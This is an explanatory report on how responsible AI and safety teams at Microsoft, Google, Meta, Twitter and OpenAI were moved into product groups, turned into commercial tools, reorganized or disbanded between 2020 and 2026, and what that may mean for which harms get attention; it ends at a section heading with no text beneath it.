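# What happens to safety priorities when responsible AI becomes a product line

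## What responsible AI teams do and the two ways their work becomes commercial

Responsible AI is the work a company does to find, measure and reduce harms from its own AI systems, including unfair treatment of some groups, unsafe content, loss of privacy and misuse. The work began mostly in research and policy groups. Since about 2020, technology companies have moved much of it into the teams that build and ship AI products and turned some of it into tools for customers.

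Responsible AI has loose boundaries. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners and counted fairness, explainability, accountability, privacy, accessibility and safety as parts of it. They date most companies' active interest to 2018. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though academics contributed to most of the studies they reviewed. In the University of Washington Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026), Steph Ballard, Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice, defines the work more optimistically as using trustworthy AI on "the most pressing societal challenges" while adding safeguards against the risks. Ballard counts biological and chemical weapons, cyberwarfare and the manipulation of beliefs among those risks.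 The same job title can therefore cover work on a recruiting tool that ranks women lower and on a model that could help someone make a nerve agent.

### What the work consists of

Someone first has to write a harm taxonomy, a list of the categories of harm that a tool, test or policy covers. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the company's internal list includes dozens of risks, among them security, privacy and psychological ones. Testers then look for a system's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm, which is called red teaming.

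Measurement at scale comes next. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed with the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, describes a set-up with three parts: the AI system under test, a second model that plays a hostile user, and a third that grades their conversations using instructions from human experts. Staff compare these grades with human ones and adjust the instructions. Microsoft concedes in the report that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings.

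Once a team has found a harm, it can retrain the model, drop a feature or add a guardrail, which is software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags those it scores as harmful. The choice often depends on timing. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One interviewee had noticed that product teams nearly always turned to responsible AI at the end of development, and therefore prioritized fixes that could still be made at that stage over slower ones such as collecting new data.

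Teams can do all of this before the public gets a model, as pre-deployment research, or after release, as post-deployment research on what the model does once people use it.

### Four places in a company

A responsible AI team's position in the company largely determines who funds it and whom it has to please. Companies rarely publish these teams' budgets, and reporting lines vary, so the table shows only the usual pattern.

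| Where the team sits | Who pays | What counts as success | Power over a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | The company's research budget | Publications, and methods that other teams take up | Usually none beyond advice |
| Policy or compliance office | Head office, often alongside the lawyers | Few breaches of law or of company rules | Often a formal review, which executives can overrule |
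| Trust and safety | The running costs of the platform | Less abuse, and quick handling of crises | Varies; some companies have required its approval |
| Product engineering team | The product's own budget | Shipping on time, quality, number of users | Can change the product directly, but its managers set the date |

Research groups and policy offices are central teams, which sit outside the product teams and advise or review them. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022), a catalogue of job roles, describes a researcher's job as contributing to the wider field of fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE) as well as solving internal problems. An engineer's job is to build tools and testing routines. Having an audience outside the company gives researchers some freedom in what they study, but it doesn't bring them closer to a product launch. A member of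 one central team told Ahlawat and colleagues that the team had its own engineers, designers and product managers: "We had all of that stuff, but we didn't have a product." Its staff had to search the company for products to work on.

A policy or compliance office is harder to ignore, because other teams may have to consult it. Product teams at Microsoft must notify the Office of Responsible AI of "sensitive uses", those that could affect someone's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. The company reports more than 450 reviews of such uses between July 2025 and June 2026, along with nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI features and products. These counts do not measure how often a reviewer refuses. Under its policy for the most capable models, Microsoft has also promised to pause development and deployment of a model if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently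 reduce.

People higher up usually have final authority. About a year after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI set up an advisory group to review safety reports, but Tong reported that executives would make the decisions and the board could reverse them. A compliance office gets its real influence from the law. One of Ahlawat's interviewees explained that if a lawyer says regulation requires a change, this "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".

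Trust and safety teams write and enforce the rules on content and conduct in a company's products. Much of this work is unrelated to AI ethics, but the two overlap. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, some of whom belonged to trust and safety or civic integrity teams. Trust and safety teams gain influence in emergencies. Staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams gave them much more leeway during elections and periods of unrest.

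Risk reviewers' formal power over launches can be large, but it can also shrink, as it has at Meta. For years, risk assessors had to approve every update before it could reach the company's billions of users, checking for risks to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of toxic content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that product teams would instead fill in a questionnaire, get an instant automated decision in most cases, and judge for themselves whether to request a human review. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, but the documents showed that it was also considering automation for youth risk and AI safety.

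The remaining place for safety staff is the product engineering team, where they can see the plans and change the code but work among people with other goals. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not experts in privacy: "It's not what they are primarily evaluated on." *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) describes product managers, usually at larger companies, who did little about responsible AI because they believed another team had already dealt with it.

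Many companies mix these arrangements. Microsoft has an executive council at the top, the Office of Responsible AI in the middle and responsible AI "champions" within product groups. A central red team, independent of product teams, tests systems the company rates as high-risk, while the teams that build other systems generally test their own. A clear organization chart does not guarantee influence, however. At a company with established guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before the shipping date was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

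### Embedding and selling

Responsible AI work becomes commercial in two ways. The first is embedding, where companies place safety staff inside the teams that build and ship AI systems. The second is selling, where companies offer customers safety tools, either for a fee or as a feature of a paid platform. A safety product is any such tool, whether it tests, filters or monitors AI systems.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. A company plans to launch a customer-service assistant on 1 June. In mid-May, a reviewer on the team finds that the assistant misreads complaints from people who write English as a second language, and refuses them refunds more often than it does other customers. A proper repair needs new data and six more weeks. The reviewer's manager has promised the June date, so even if everyone on the team agrees that the problem is real, the company will probably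 add a warning label and a quick filter, and schedule the repair for the autumn release.

Elsewhere in the same company, another team sells a guardrail, and its largest customer is a bank. This team has a buyer to satisfy rather than a June date to meet, and the buyer compares products on price, speed, false alarms and whether they catch leaked account numbers. With far more money than the reviewer could have raised, the team may well build excellent protection against leaked account numbers in forty languages. But it will hear about the refund problem only if the bank does, and the bank will hear only if enough people complain or somebody sues.

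A launch date therefore discourages slow repairs, even for harms that everyone on the team can see. A team that must satisfy a buyer also has less reason to repair harms that the buyer neither suffers nor notices, even when the repair is cheap.

Companies such as Microsoft do both at once. Microsoft released PyRIT, a red-teaming tool, to outside developers in February 2024, and in April 2025 announced the tool's integration into Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Custom systems for particular customers made up nearly 30% of the sensitive-use cases in Microsoft's latest count, so some of its internal review is also client work.

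Sarah Bird's career at Microsoft follows the same path. She was one of the founding researchers of the company's FATE group and later worked on AI fairness at Facebook. O'Reilly's *Sarah Bird*, a conference biography from around 2019, lists her as a principal program manager back at Microsoft, leading the development of responsible AI tools in its Azure Machine Learning service. She then led responsible AI for another group of cloud services, according to TWIML AI's *Sarah Bird*, and she is now chief product officer of responsible AI. Her official profile, Microsoft's *Sarah Bird*, describes a team that works "both for the company and for customers building with AI". The team embedded its work in Microsoft's own products by helping to build the Copilot assistants, and it sells customers filtering and testing tools, which Masters of Scale's *Sarah Bird* lists by name.

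Microsoft Research still studies how to measure harms from AI, so not all of the research moved into products when Bird did. Bird's career alone cannot show which harms gained or lost attention in that move.

### Three expectations

People who do this work and people who study it disagree about how the move toward products is likely to affect safety priorities. Their views fall into three groups.

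Some people, including Bird, expect safety work to achieve more the closer it is to the product. In a 2025 interview with Microsoft, she said that responsible AI belongs in the whole development process, "not just bolted on at the end", and that she sees safety issues as "a measure of quality". The argument is that staff inside a product team learn of its plans earlier than an outside reviewer does, know how the system really works, and can fix problems themselves instead of only writing a memo. Ahlawat and colleagues describe some companies that had built fairness measures into the software engineers use to compare versions of a product, so that a fairness test ran with every comparison without anyone requesting it.

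Practitioners held this view well before the current boom. Interviewees in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) said that roles within product groups helped them, although they also credited research groups and internal review boards. If advocates of closeness are right, companies that embed safety staff in product groups should catch harms earlier and fix more of them before launch.

Critics expect commerce to narrow the work to harms that customers, courts or the press notice. Ahlawat and colleagues call the outcome "minimum viable ethics", a play on the minimum viable product, the most basic version of a product worth releasing. In their account, ethics staff have little authority, so they win changes by presenting a harm as a legal risk, a quality defect or a public-relations crisis. A harm that fits none of those descriptions rarely gets attention. This can happen without anyone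 intending it, because staff learn which requests succeed and scale back the rest before making them. Ali and colleagues point to a further pressure, which is that companies reward measurable results and the benefits of ethics work are hard to measure. If the critics are right, the neglected harms should be those that affect small groups, people who are not customers, or society as a whole over a long period.

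The remaining expectation is that commerce plays a much smaller part, because priorities follow regulation, ease of measurement and new model abilities, and would have shifted anyway. The review by Deng and colleagues partly supports this. European practitioners in the studies they reviewed often traced their awareness of responsible AI to EU rules, and privacy, where strong laws already existed, ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' concerns. Microsoft explains its own changes in similar terms. It analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting its internal rulebook, and over 30% of its latest sensitive-use cases involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Ease of measurement could also shape priorities without commercial pressure, since a university lab with nothing to sell would still find it easier to count slurs in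 a transcript than to measure a gradual loss of trust.

A new regulation could count as evidence for either the critics' view or this one, because it can change a company's priorities directly or worry customers, who then demand a tool. Microsoft, for example, calls trust "a key adoption enabler" and says that customers in regulated sectors need confidence in their AI suppliers. Organizations with no product are a better test. If university researchers and public institutes turned to the same harms in the same years, commerce probably explains little of the change. The critics have a case if those groups kept working on harms that companies dropped.

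## Reorganizations and layoffs at Microsoft, Google and Meta

Since 2020, Microsoft, Google and Meta have each dissolved, split or moved at least one responsible AI team, and Google has done so several times. Leaked audio, press reports and the companies' own memos give dates for most of these changes and show where the staff went, but contain much less about what work they stopped doing.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

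Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was part of the company's AI organization. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which broke the news of the team's closure in March 2023, reports that Ethics and Society showed product staff how the Office of Responsible AI's principles applied to them when they did not see it themselves. The team also wrote new rules where none existed and designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helped designers imagine the harms a product might cause.

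In October 2022 a reorganization cut the team to about seven people. In meeting audio that Platformer obtained, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, said that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing very hard to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the company. One employee asked him to reconsider, saying that the company's negative effects on society were significant. Montgomery declined, because "the pressures remain the same", but said that the team was "evolving" rather than going away, and that more of its energy would move into individual product teams. On 6 March 2023, Microsoft told the remaining members in a video meeting that it was eliminating the team.

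In the recording, a senior manager speaking privately tied a cut in a safety team to the race to ship a product, and such direct evidence is rare. But it explains only the October transfers. The March layoffs came during a company-wide cut of 10,000 jobs, and Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, pointed out that layoffs were then fashionable across the industry, which made any arguably redundant role easy to cut.

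Microsoft gave its own account in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), about seven weeks after the news broke. It said that in 2022 it had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use models such as GPT-4, and had moved former Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams. It had then wound down what was left of Ethics and Society, which affected seven people. Microsoft said it based the decision on its experience of which structures get responsible AI practices adopted most widely. This account and Platformer's agree on nearly all the facts and differ mainly over motive. Both motives could be real, since an executive in a hurry to ship might also believe that safety staff do more good inside product teams.

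The team's last big subject was Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology. In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E to generate images from text. Testers had found that prompts containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team thought few artists had likely consented to their work being used as training data. It also objected to new OpenAI terms that gave users full ownership of the images they generated. Its proposals included blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace where people who searched for an artist's name could buy that artist's real work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea and launched the tool in test countries. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch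 to address the concerns in the memo.

In the memo, team members argued largely from money and reputation, warning of "brand damage" to the artists and bad publicity for Microsoft. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees described the same habit of presenting an ethical objection as a business risk, and evidently a central team with philosophers on its staff had adopted it too. The members wrote the memo before the team was closed and, by their own account, lost the argument, which complicates any claim that closing the team let the harm through.

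Outside observers disagreed about what the closure meant. In TechTarget's *Reasons for and effects of Microsoft cutting AI ethics unit*, Cansu Canca of Northeastern University argued that an office that only sets rules reduces ethics to compliance, and that someone still has to work out what the principles require in a particular case. The analyst R. "Ray" Wang had heard that the ethics team was slowing work related to OpenAI. That fits Montgomery's remarks, but it is hearsay. William McKeon-White, an analyst at Forrester, wondered whether Microsoft was handing more of its ethics work to OpenAI.

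Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had spread ethical principles across its organization when she visited several years earlier, but that the arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without an extra team at the center. If Bryson is right, responsible AI practice in Microsoft's product groups should have weakened after 2023. That prediction can't be tested cleanly, because Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, so its embedded staff were never without a central team.

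### How many people Microsoft has

Microsoft's main reply to its critics was that it had added responsible AI staff elsewhere. A spokesperson told both Meyer and TechTarget that over six years the company had enlarged its Office of Responsible AI and increased the number of people in product teams who make sure it follows its AI principles. The spokesperson gave no numbers, but Microsoft reported in its May 2023 post that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI across policy, engineering, research and sales. Of these, 129 did so full time, and for the rest it was a core part of their job.

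A year later, Microsoft had 400 people working on responsible AI. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024), which took the figure from Microsoft's first annual transparency report, says more than half of them now did this work full time. Gizmodo's *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year* says the team grew by 16.6% in the second half of 2023.

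The number of full-time staff therefore rose by more than 70, while the total rose by about 50. Unless many part-time staff left, some of them must have become full-time, which would still increase the hours worked. According to Bloomberg Law, some of the people added to the total came from inside the company, so they were not all new hires.

The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), a critique by an advocacy group, counted the 400 as about 300 full-time posts and compared them with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023. It concluded that at most 4% of the company's AI workforce was working on responsible AI. That percentage gives a better sense of scale than a headcount alone, but it is rough. The 300 is a guess, the workforce estimate was already a year old, and Microsoft's 400 includes people in policy and sales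 whom a count of AI employees might miss.

The governance chapters of Microsoft's two later transparency reports describe roles but give no new total. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a chain of responsibility that has developed since the company started its champions program in 2020. In each major group, a corporate vice president is accountable for compliance with responsible AI policy, a division lead runs the process day to day, and "lead champs" keep individual teams informed. The vice presidents also sit on the company's Responsible AI Council. This is a strong form of embedding, because the accountable person is an executive in the business rather than an outside reviewer, but that executive may also want the product to ship.

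In the 2026 report, Microsoft names one group in which it has been investing more, the staff who build custom AI systems for particular customers. Some of its recent spending on responsible AI staff has therefore gone to people who work directly for clients. Of the custom systems that went through Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, nearly 21% were for healthcare and life sciences and 10% were for financial services.

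### Google's repeated moves

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI research team, left after executives demanded that she withdraw a paper critical of Google's technology or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru said Google had fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two weeks later a group of Google's AI researchers sent management demands for new policies and leaders. In January 2021 the company locked the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, out of its network.

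In February 2021 Google put several teams under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, they included the Ethical AI team, other fairness teams working on machine learning, computer vision and language, and the engineers who built fairness products. Megan Kacholia, the manager who had dismissed Gebru, lost responsibility for the researchers. Croak said there was "quite a lot of conflict" in the field over whose definition of fairness or safety to use, and wanted people to discuss it more diplomatically.

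Google did the reverse of embedding, gathering scattered staff into one center in response to a staff revolt rather than a product launch. But the new center combined researchers with people who built products, so by 2021 the two groups already shared a boss. Departures continued after the reorganization. Samy Bengio, a research manager whom the Ethical AI team regarded as an ally, resigned in April 2021. Google answered its critics with numbers, as Microsoft did later. In BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, a spokesperson cited hundreds of people working on responsible AI and more than 200 publications in the previous year.

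A different group, the Responsible Innovation team, checked whether projects complied with Google's AI principles. In 2022 Google moved it into the office of compliance and integrity, part of the global affairs division, which also handles lobbying and public policy. According to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a digest of a WIRED report, the small team did more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot. In January 2024 its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, suddenly left the role and Google split the team. BTW Media reported that 10% of the team would stay and 90% would move to trust and safety. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details, and some employees doubted this claim.

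Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* places trust and safety within global affairs, the division the team already belonged to, so most of its members stayed in the same division. They moved from an office that judged projects against written principles to one that deals with abuse and, increasingly, with testing.

Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind in April 2023 but kept responsible AI in Google Research, under James Manyika, as Fortune (2023) reported. Earlier that year, Google's parent, Alphabet, had moved DeepMind's costs in its financial reporting from "Other Bets", its longer-term ventures, to corporate costs, because DeepMind's technology was going into other parts of the business.

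A year later, in April 2024, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced in a memo titled *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would also join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He mentioned that other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, where the company was investing more in AI testing, which probably refers to the January split. Pichai expected the changes to clarify who was responsible for what and to tighten the "feedback loop between models, products, and users". He also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more red teaming. The memo's general theme was speed, and Pichai presented all the reorganizations as ways to "work better and faster".

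In August 2026 Google moved in the opposite direction, announcing that it would transfer DeepMind's AI responsibility unit, roughly 90 people, to global affairs. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the story after reviewing the internal email, and *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) summarizes her report. The unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. Staff told managers that the transfer would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the teams behind Gemini, Google's main AI model, were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

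*Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) describes the transfer as part of a wider reorganization in early September and mentions another concern, that the team would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, lists independence and access to information among the staff's concerns.

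Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, also stepped back from chief executive to chair that summer. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he wrote that he would work on "strategic and global AGI matters" while others ran the lab. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its separation from the parent company, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputed this, and a spokesperson said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*. Nolan also reports that a new Gemini model had by then missed three release dates. The lab was plainly under high commercial pressure, but no public evidence connects the missed dates to the transfer of the responsibility unit.

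Google's reasons for its 2024 and 2026 decisions are hard to reconcile. In 2024 the company wanted responsible AI researchers near the models, but in 2026 it wanted responsibility staff near one another, even if that moved them away from the models. Because Google gave reasons for moving staff in both directions, its stated reasons are weak evidence of its motives, though each is reasonable on its own and the company may have changed its mind after two years' experience. The 90 may not be the same people who arrived in 2024, since DeepMind already had responsibility staff of its own.

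Google's global affairs division, which articles about the transfer tend to call the lobbying arm, also includes compliance staff. If trust and safety still belongs to the division, it now holds most of Google's known responsibility teams. Lobbyists would prefer that the company not publish embarrassing test results, while compliance officers have reason to want the tests done, at least for risks that a law mentions. Which group has more influence over the 90 people will probably matter more than the division's name.

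### Meta and Twitter

Meta disbanded two teams with similar names. The first was Responsible Innovation, a group formerly directed by Zvika Krieger that worked with product teams on the possible harms of new products. Meta closed it in September 2022 and said most of its members would do similar work elsewhere in the company.

The second, Responsible AI, started in 2019 and looked for problems in how Meta trained its AI systems, such as data that represented too narrow a range of people. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta was breaking it up. Most members moved to the generative AI product group, which Meta had set up that February, and others to the teams that build its AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of its core products and technologies, and that they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

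Of the changes at these companies, this one comes closest to simply embedding responsible AI staff in a product group. But Meta's central team already had little power. Business Insider had reported earlier in 2023 that layoffs had left Responsible AI a shell of a team, that it had little autonomy, and that it had to negotiate at length with other departments over its projects. Members who joined the generative AI group may have lost little power and may even have gained some, because for the first time they worked next to the people who could change the product.

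Meta's later changes affected how it made decisions more than how it organized teams. The 2025 plan that Allyn and Bond described moved routine approval of product updates from human risk assessors to an automated system. In October 2025, according to press reports, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organization and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual review. The company had presented automation as a way to reserve human experts for new and complicated problems, which is compatible with needing fewer experts. Meta has not said how many of the lost jobs involved such problems, so it is unclear whether the cuts left fewer people to review them.

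In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off about half its staff, including nearly all of the team that studied the ethics of its machine learning. Musk explained the layoffs as a whole by saying that Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. Nobody claimed that the ethics work was moving closer to the product. The team had been unusually open about its findings. It had published an analysis of racial and gender bias in the software that cropped users' photos, and had then offered outsiders prize money for finding more.

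### Where the teams went

The table lists the main moves and closures in date order. It leaves out job cuts, such as those at Meta, that shrank a group without moving or closing it.

| When | Team or function | Where it had been | Where it went | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2021 | Google, Ethical AI and fairness teams | Several research and engineering groups | One center under Marian Croak | More diplomatic debate, so that the field can advance |
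| 2022 | Google, Responsible Innovation | Not reported | Compliance office in global affairs | Not reported |
| Sept 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | Central team | Disbanded | Most members to do similar work elsewhere |
| Oct 2022 | Microsoft, most of Ethics and Society | Central team in the AI organization | Mainly user research and design teams | More effort inside product teams, under pressure to ship |
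| Nov 2022 | Twitter, machine learning ethics | Central team | Laid off | Company-wide losses |
| March 2023 | Microsoft, last seven members of Ethics and Society | Central team in the AI organization | Laid off | Structures that spread the practice more effectively |
| Nov 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Central team | Generative AI product group; some to AI infrastructure | Closer to core products and technologies |
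| Jan 2024 | Google, about 90% of Responsible Innovation | Compliance office in global affairs | Trust and safety, also in global affairs | Work to continue in a stronger form |
| April 2024 | Google, responsible AI research teams | Google Research | DeepMind | Closer to where the models are built |
| 2025 | Meta, approval of routine product updates | Human risk assessors | Automated system and product teams | Human experts kept for new and complex issues |
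| Sept 2026 | Google, about 90 responsibility staff | DeepMind | Global affairs | Responsibility teams closer together |

Only one row, Google's transfer of April 2024, strictly fits the common description of this history as a shift from research to product, and even there the destination was a research lab that also builds commercial models. Microsoft's transfers of October 2022 and both of Meta's later changes ended in product teams, but none of them began in a research lab. Ethics and Society had always worked on product design. Google's four other moves all led to a central, compliance or policy unit. The remaining three rows are closures, two by layoff and one by dispersal.

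"Loss of separate standing" describes more of the table. After most of these changes, responsible AI staff answered to an executive whose main job was shipping a product, legal compliance or government relations. This affects which harms the staff are likely to work on. A product manager has reason to care about harms that drive away users, and a compliance officer about harms named in a statute. Neither has an obvious reason to pay for a study of how image generators affect illustrators' incomes, unless the illustrators sue.

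Where people were moved also gives some support to doubts that commerce explains most of what happened. If sales were the only motive, Google would have had little reason to move 90 people away from the teams that build Gemini. Regulation is a plausible explanation, because a company that expects inspections may want its testers near its lawyers. Another is that the company wanted to control awkward findings. The public record is not enough to distinguish these explanations for 2026, but it is for Microsoft in October 2022, because somebody recorded the meeting.

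### What an organization chart cannot show

An organization chart doesn't show whether safety work continued after a reorganization. A designer who moved from Ethics and Society to a user research team might have kept studying the harms of image generators or stopped entirely, and the chart would look the same. A team can also keep its name after losing most of its staff. Google's Responsible Innovation team still existed in early 2024 with a tenth of its former members.

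To find out what work stopped, a researcher would need lists of projects from before and after each change, estimates of the staff time spent on them, and a record of the launches that reviewers delayed or altered. Companies seldom publish any of this, but a partial comparison is occasionally possible. The 2022 memo on Bing Image Creator was mostly about artists. Microsoft now uses its own image models in that product, and its 2026 transparency report lists explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks its developers identified for those models, but does not list imitation of living artists.

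This comparison supports only limited conclusions. A list of key risks is a summary, and Microsoft may deal with artists' complaints through its lawyers or through what it discloses about training data. The models are also different, and child safety is a grave risk by any standard. Still, two dated lists of harms for the same product from the same company are the kind of evidence that would settle the question, and a reporting line can't provide it.

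Review counts are a little more informative than organization charts. Microsoft's sensitive-use program has handled over 1,900 cases since 2019, and nearly a quarter of them came in the 12 months to June 2026, which make up about a seventh of that period. Reviewing at Microsoft clearly did not decline after the Ethics and Society team closed. But a review can take five minutes or a month, and without knowing how many people reviewed the cases, nobody can tell whether each one got more or less attention than before.

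### Why closures dominate the record

The public record includes most of the dramatic cuts to safety teams but few of the hires, because closures are easier to report. A closure happens on a particular day and leaves former employees who are upset and free to talk, and who sometimes have a recording. Hiring happens one person at a time over many months, and an engineer who has just joined a product team to work on safety has no reason to contact a journalist.

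Microsoft's responsible AI workforce grew in 2023, by the company's figures, but a count of news stories would suggest that it shrank. When Microsoft laid off seven people, one outlet broke the story, others published commentary, and the company eventually gave a public explanation. When it added about 50 people later that year, the coverage consisted of short news items based on Microsoft's own report, and Bloomberg Law's also mentioned the earlier closure. The seven may still have mattered more than the 50, since a small team whose job is to object can change a launch that a larger number of part-time champions would let through.

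Company figures, by contrast, tend to overcount responsible AI staff. Microsoft's totals include people with other duties, and Google did not define who its "hundreds" included. A company under criticism has an incentive to count generously, and outsiders cannot check the figures.

Repeated coverage can also make an account seem better supported than it is, because a reader who finds four articles about a reorganization may take them for four independent confirmations. Woo's report in the Wall Street Journal led to articles in the trade press, in newsletters and on campaigners' websites within days, as WIRED's report on the Responsible Innovation team had in 2024. Most of what the public knows about Google's 2026 transfer comes from one reporter who saw one email and spoke to people unhappy about the transfer.

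## Reorganizations of safety teams at OpenAI

OpenAI has closed at least three safety teams since 2024, while growing from a research lab with one famous product into a company with annualized revenue of about $40 billion. The company began by adding safety teams, which fits poorly with critics' view that its growth caused the closures.

### Three groups in place of one

In July 2023 Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, left to work with smaller companies and spend more time with his children. OpenAI told The Verge that it wanted a technically skilled successor to build systems for the "safe use and scalable growth of our technology". By December it had given up the search and was replacing the division with three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a news brief. Safety Systems would work on deploying advanced models safely, Superalignment on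 ways to keep superhuman AI in line with human aims, and Preparedness on assessing the company's models for dangers.

A trust and safety team mostly deals with current uses of a product. Two of the three new groups worked on harms that customers had not yet reported. They did this when ChatGPT was a year old and selling well, so commercial success did not immediately displace long-range safety work at OpenAI.

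### Superalignment and its computing power

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged the team 20% of the company's computing power, according to *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, from the technology news site TNW. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

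Computing power limits what this kind of research can attempt, because testing a method on a large model requires running the model. According to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, Fortune later reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI had offered a fifth of what it had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years, but the team lasted less than one. The company could therefore have been far behind on providing it without formally breaking its promise, and outsiders can't tell how far without its allocation records.

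Leike had a stake in the dispute because he led a team competing for scarce computing power, and he soon joined Anthropic, a rival lab. But he gave up one of the most senior safety jobs in the industry to make the complaint, and he repeated it to the Financial Times in 2026. His complaint is good evidence that the team felt it got far too little support. It is less clear whether the computing power went to products or to other research.

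Some members of Superalignment moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, but many others left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported estimates by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company. He estimated that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 remained by August 2024. Kokotajlo linked the departures to OpenAI's shift toward products but did not describe them as a purge. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. He was the only source for the numbers, had left in April, and could not speak to everyone's reasons. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record.

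Goldman noted that several prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought fears about AGI were overblown. On their view, a company that moved people from hypothetical dangers to current models was correcting a mistake. But Goldman also pointed out that AGI safety researchers had produced some of the best methods for controlling current models, including ways to stop them writing malware or racist abuse. A company that cuts long-range research may therefore lose tools that its products will need later.

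### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the wider world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, saying that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. He gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) reported that part of it went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest to other departments, which Brundage did not specify.

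OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and reassigned its members, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026), which draws on a Platformer article. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, a role he described as supporting OpenAI's mission.

Closing the Mission Alignment team probably mattered less to technical research than the headlines suggested. TNW calls the team Superalignment's successor, and *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a news report, explains its purpose partly by quoting a job advertisement for OpenAI's Alignment team, which develops ways to make AI follow human intent. But OpenAI still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, five months later, so it had evidently kept a separate group doing alignment research.

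### Safety moves into research

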